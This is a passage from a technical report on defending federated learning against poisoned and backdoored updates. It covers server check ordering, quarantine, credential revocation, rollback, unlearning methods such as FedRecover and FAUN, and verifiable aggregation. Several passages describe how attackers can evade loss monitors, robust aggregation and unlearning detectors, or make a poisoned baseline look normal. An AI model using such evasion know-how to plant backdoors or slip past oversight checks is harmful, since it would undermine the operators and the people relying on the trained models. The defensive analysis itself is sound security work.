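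*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) presents a defence that monitors each participant's loss for abrupt jumps or stagnation and avoids excluding anyone. In a test on MNIST handwritten digits, divided unevenly among participants, it reached an accuracy of 0.84 under attack, compared with 0.41 for FedAvg. However, MNIST is an easy data set, and the attack manipulated the losses that the defence monitors.

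Giving a participant less weight instead of rejecting it can still be unfair. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) proposes weighting participants by their losses, and acknowledges that an honest participant with hard-to-learn data may get less weight. It also notes that when data are very uneven, corrupted data are hard to tell from data that are just different. A participant can increase its weight by reporting a falsely small loss.

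Personalised thresholds would depend partly on each participant's past updates. Suppose a children's hospital's updates are usually at a distance of 8 from the group average, while the others' are at about 3. A common limit of 6 would reject the children's hospital in every round, but a personal limit of 10 would admit it and still catch a sudden jump to 20. An insider at that hospital could send updates further from the average than insiders elsewhere without being rejected, and one that sent harmful updates from the start would make them its baseline. Like FoolsGold, the method needs participants to return from round to round. FLDetector's false alarms show that checks based on a participant's own history can still flag honest participants.

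Human review is realistic only for small federations. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, ten honest hospitals would produce about 25 false alarms in 50 rounds, which a consortium office could investigate. A reviewer can learn little from thousands of parameters, but can ask whether the hospital has opened a new ward or changed its coding software. A dishonest insider could invent an explanation, so the reviewer would need to see evidence. With phones, the same rate would produce 50 false alarms per 1,000 updates, too many for any office to investigate, and reviewers can't ask anonymous participants for an explanation.

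### No confirmed attack on a deployed system

A general web search found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a federated system in actual use, but it did not cover news archives or incident databases, which might contain one. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, covers cases from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. The chapter draws on academic research as well as documented incidents, so some of its case studies may not describe attacks on working systems.

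The lack of known cases fits the argument that attackers have more profitable things to do. It is also evidence against frequent, crude attacks, since operators would probably notice a ruined model, but it is little evidence about subtle ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that a provider whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that the model could have reached 85, because the provider has no reliable benchmark. A backdoor may stay inactive until the attacker uses it, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates that investigators would want to examine. An operator that finds an attack may also prefer not to publish it.

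Suppose 100 federations had operated without a reported attack. If every attack were reported, an attack rate above 3 per cent would be unlikely, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If only one attack in ten were reported, the same record would be compatible with a rate of almost 30 per cent.

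## In what order should the checks run, and what happens when one fails?

A consortium of ten hospitals can run the checks described so far in sequence. Suppose hospital 4 sends an update for round 20 of study A.

| Step | What the server checks | If the check fails | What it logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Connection | Certificate is valid and not revoked | Refuse | Serial number, time, result |
| 2. Permission | Hospital may train in this study and round | Refuse | Policy version, failed condition |
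| 3. Signature and freshness | Signature, hash, study, round and nonce | Reject | Signed message |
| 4. Form | Names, shapes, finite values | Reject and ask for a new file | First fault found |
| 5. Norm | Length is within the limit | Clip, and review repeated cases | Length before and after |
| 6. Comparison | Update resembles the others | Quarantine, but still run step 7 | Score and threshold |
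| 7. Test on data | Loss does not rise too far | Quarantine and human review | Losses, version of the test data |
| 8. Combination | Enough updates remain for the robust rule | Stop the round | Hashes and weights of the combined updates |
| 9. Test before release | Combined model works overall and at each hospital | Keep the previous model and start a human review | Results, name of the approver |

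### Why this order?

The early checks take very little computing time. Verifying a signed update took 2.5 milliseconds in Das and colleagues' tests, whereas a test on data has to run the model on every test example. If an outsider floods the server with junk, the first three steps remove it before it uses much computing time.

Some steps also depend on earlier ones. The server must check the signature on the raw file before loading it, because loading a malicious file can run code. It must reject NaN values before it measures the norm. The median and Krum rely on the issuer to have kept Sybil identities out.

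Comparing the updates with one another has to wait until the round's deadline, when they are all in. An unusual result shouldn't be enough to discard an update, because a rare-disease centre's update can look as unusual as an attacker's. Testing the update on data gives a reviewer more evidence, but an unusual update that passes may still contain a backdoor.

Under secure aggregation, the server can't run steps 6 and 7 itself. The hospitals would have to prove the norms of their updates or use an enclave, and the test before release would matter more.

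### Rejection or quarantine

Steps 1 to 4 each give a definite pass or fail, so the server can reject a submission automatically and tell the hospital why. An honest hospital that sent a damaged file can then send another before the deadline.

Steps 6 and 7 provide only statistical evidence. A quarantined update stays out of the round, but the server keeps an encrypted copy. It also keeps the model that the update started from, so that a reviewer can repeat the tests. Training has usually moved on by the time the reviewer decides, and a round 20 update is out of date by round 25. If the reviewer clears the hospital, the operators should adjust the threshold for later rounds instead of adding the old update.

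### A credential revoked mid-round

Suppose hospital 4 submits a valid update at 22:00, and the issuer revokes the hospital's certificate at 23:00 after a report of a stolen key. The server is due to combine the updates at 02:00. It should repeat steps 1 and 2 with a fresh revocation list just before then.

If the operators learn of the theft after the server has combined the updates, the server can return to the round 19 model and combine the other nine stored updates, as long as round 21 hasn't started. The operators also need to find out when the thief obtained the key. If that was in round 15, they have to review several earlier rounds too.

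GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, treats such cases as emergencies in its federated learning guide, first released in July 2026 (*Credits and Version History*, 2026). The guide's *Appendices* put the acceptance of an unauthorised participant in the highest of four severity levels. The operators should suspend the run, preserve the evidence and assess whether they have to notify anyone. The appendices also schedule an automatic check of the revocation list every four hours, which might miss an outdated list between 23:00 and 02:00.

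### A validation service that is down

If the service that tests updates on data crashes during round 20, the operators face the same choice as when the server can't reach the revocation list. Pausing training is safer and would be consistent with FLA³'s denial by default, and a hospital model can usually wait a few hours.

A consortium that can't wait could continue training provisionally. The server would save every update and model, block any release, and run the missed tests when the service returns. If an update from round 20 then failed, the consortium would repeat the training from that round. This limits the loss to a few rounds of work, but requires the server to keep individual updates.

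A service that is running but no longer works properly can be harder to notice than one that has crashed. GovTech Singapore recommends "dead-man heartbeats", signals that a monitoring program sends only when its own check succeeds. If the signal stops, the operators assume there is a fault. Its guide applies this to certificates, revocation lists and similar controls, but a consortium could extend it to update checks by regularly submitting one known good update and one known bad one. If the service accepts both, it needs repair, even if it responds normally.

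### A poisoned update discovered ten rounds later

Suppose the consortium learns after round 30 that hospital 4's round 20 update was poisoned. Its first priority is to stop people from using the current model. GovTech Singapore's rollback procedure restores the previous approved model, blocks export of the failed version and records the decision.

The consortium could repair the new model by returning to the copy saved after round 19 and repeating 11 rounds without hospital 4. This works only if the earlier rounds contained no bad updates. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the server doesn't know in which round an attack began. The consortium has a reliable starting point if new software at hospital 4 swapped the labels on a known date, but if the hospital was malicious, all its earlier updates are suspect.

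*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes an automatic rollback, in which the server restores the last approved model when a round sharply increases the reported losses. A backdoor that leaves those losses unchanged would not trigger the rollback.

Continuing to train without hospital 4 may not remove a backdoor either. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (NIST, 2025), most backdoors fade if the compromised participants don't take part regularly. But a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker places it in the parameters the model uses least.

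Retraining from the beginning is the most reliable remedy, provided the consortium has removed every attacker. It may also be quick for a small model. In Tertulino and colleagues' simulation, local training took about 5 seconds per round, or about four minutes for all 50 rounds. Retraining over thousands of rounds on phones would be a much greater burden.

FedRecover reduces the participants' share of this work. The server starts again from the initial model, without the attackers, and estimates most of the honest updates from stored ones:

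$$\hat{g} = \bar{g} + H(\hat{w} - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the update a participant originally sent, $\bar{w}$ the shared model it started from, and $\hat{w}$ the recovered model at the same round. $H$ estimates how the update changes as the model changes. Suppose a hospital sent 0.5 when a parameter was 2.0, the recovered parameter is 1.8, and $H$ is 1.5. The estimated update is 0.5 + 1.5 × (−0.2) = 0.2.

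Errors in FedRecover's estimated updates build up, so participants compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. They also do so when an estimate looks abnormally large. In a test with 40 malicious participants out of 100, a backdoor worked every time before recovery. FedRecover and retraining both reduced its success to 1 per cent, with the same test error, but FedRecover saved participants an average of 88 per cent of the work of retraining.

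That test ran for 2,000 rounds. With the same settings, a 50-round hospital model would need real updates in at least 27 rounds, a saving of no more than 46 per cent. The server also has to store every participant's updates, which took up to 200 gigabytes in the experiments. Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't allow this, and anyone who breaks into the server later could steal the stored updates. FedRecover's mathematical guarantee relies on assumptions that may not hold for neural networks, so the evidence that it works on them is experimental.

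Federated unlearning means removing a participant's influence from a trained model. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called FAUN, which starts from the poisoned model instead of restarting training. The server averages each attacker's last ten updates and uses a small clean data set to find a change close to that average that would do even more harm. It subtracts the result from the model in each of the first ten recovery rounds, while the honest participants continue training.

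The table compares FAUN with other methods on MNIST, giving accuracy and backdoor success in per cent when 6 out of 20 participants are malicious.

| Method | Accuracy after a general attack | Accuracy after a backdoor attack | Backdoor success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 | |
| Retraining | 97.8 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 406 |
| FAUN | 96.3 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 124 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 90.4 | 0.5 | 744–790 |
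| FedEraser | 95.3 | 91.8 | 1.1 | 490 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 93.7 | 0.8 | 338–376 |

FedRecover took longer than retraining in this test. Cao and colleagues' figure of 88 per cent covers only the participants' work, so the two results don't conflict. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) reports that FedEraser, which adjusts stored updates, is up to four times faster than retraining, but here it was slower. FAUN was faster mainly because it ran for 50 rounds instead of 200. FAUN is also Zhao and colleagues' own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

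FAUN might not help with hospital 4. If the hospital attacked only in round 20, its last ten updates, from rounds 21 to 30, are honest, and the server would subtract the wrong contribution. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) also proposes recovery from a limited window of stored history, so an attack older than the window could cause a similar problem.

All these methods depend on finding the attackers first. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) warns that adaptive attackers may evade the detectors that guide unlearning. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) explains that good scores after unlearning don't prove that the operator removed the attacker's influence, and it remains unclear who should check. The recovered model should at least go through step 9 again, including a test with the attacker's trigger if the consortium knows it.

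### Who checks the issuer, the administrator and the server?

A corrupt issuer could approve ten fictitious hospitals. In a small consortium, the members could prevent this by requiring a second organisation to approve each newcomer and by publishing every new certificate to all members. If they discover the issuer's key has been compromised, they have to replace the issuer and renew every certificate. GovTech Singapore's procedure lets the server temporarily trust both the old and new issuers "where needed". After a compromise, this overlap would also keep the attacker's certificates valid, so it should be very short or omitted.

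An administrator could switch off the median for one round and restore it afterwards. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* recommends giving staff only the access they need, only for as long as they need it, using change controls, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. A consortium could also require two people to approve each change. If hospitals included a hash of the current policy in their signatures, the server couldn't change the rules without notifying them or leaving a mismatch in the records.

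The server itself could admit ten updates and then combine a different set. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for hospitals to detect this without seeing one another's updates. An authenticator is a kind of signature on a list of numbers. These authenticators are homomorphic, meaning here that the server can combine several into a valid authenticator for the sum of the lists.

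Suppose hospitals A, B and C send masked versions of 2, 3 and 4, each with an authenticator made with that hospital's private key. The server recovers the sum, 9, and combines the authenticators. Each hospital checks the result with all three public keys. If the server returns 10, the check fails, because the server can't create an authenticator for the extra 1 without a hospital's private key.

For a million parameters, a hospital needed 2.8 seconds to create its authenticators and about 10 milliseconds to verify the result, excluding the time for secure aggregation. The numbers have to be rounded. Rounding to four decimal places did not affect accuracy, but rounding to two reduced it from 79 to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

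The hospitals also need a trusted party to set up the system and a reliable public list of keys. They have to agree on who took part, because the server could leave out C's update and claim it never arrived. The authenticators should also cover the round number. Otherwise, the server could return a genuine sum from an earlier round. Bottoni and colleagues don't mention a round number in their simplified description.

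A larger limitation is that the method verifies only sums and similar linear calculations. Hospitals could use it with FedAvg, if each first multiplies its update by its sample count, but not with the median or Krum. A consortium that uses the median could instead let an independent auditor repeat some rounds from the stored, signed updates. The auditor would see individual updates, so the hospitals would have to trust the auditor. Neither approach detects a poisoned update that the server combined correctly.

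### What official guidance covers

The Singapore guide covers identity, logging and recovery in much more detail than checking updates. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* describes a training sequence in which the server combines the updates as soon as they arrive, with no separate check. The security page suggests monitoring update statistics and considering robust aggregation, but leaves the operator to choose the method and threshold.

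The guide describes a pre-release poisoning test in one line, without specifying which attacks to try or what counts as a pass. GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* makes passing the agreed robustness tests a condition for production use.

GovTech Singapore recommends a check before training starts. Each participant approves a description of its data, including how it defines the labels, and the consortium compares how common each outcome is across participants. If a hospital has swapped its labels, so that a 2 per cent death rate appears as 98 per cent, the consortium can spot the error before the hospital sends an update. A malicious hospital could still falsify its description.

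NIST's taxonomy supports using several checks but doesn't specify their order. It warns that determined attackers can design updates that get past robust aggregation, and that clipping and added noise give only partial protection and usually reduce accuracy. It also describes real poisoning attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. In each case the attackers acted after the first release and relied on the system continuing to learn, although none of these systems used federated learning. A consortium that keeps training after release therefore has to repeat the release test for every new version.
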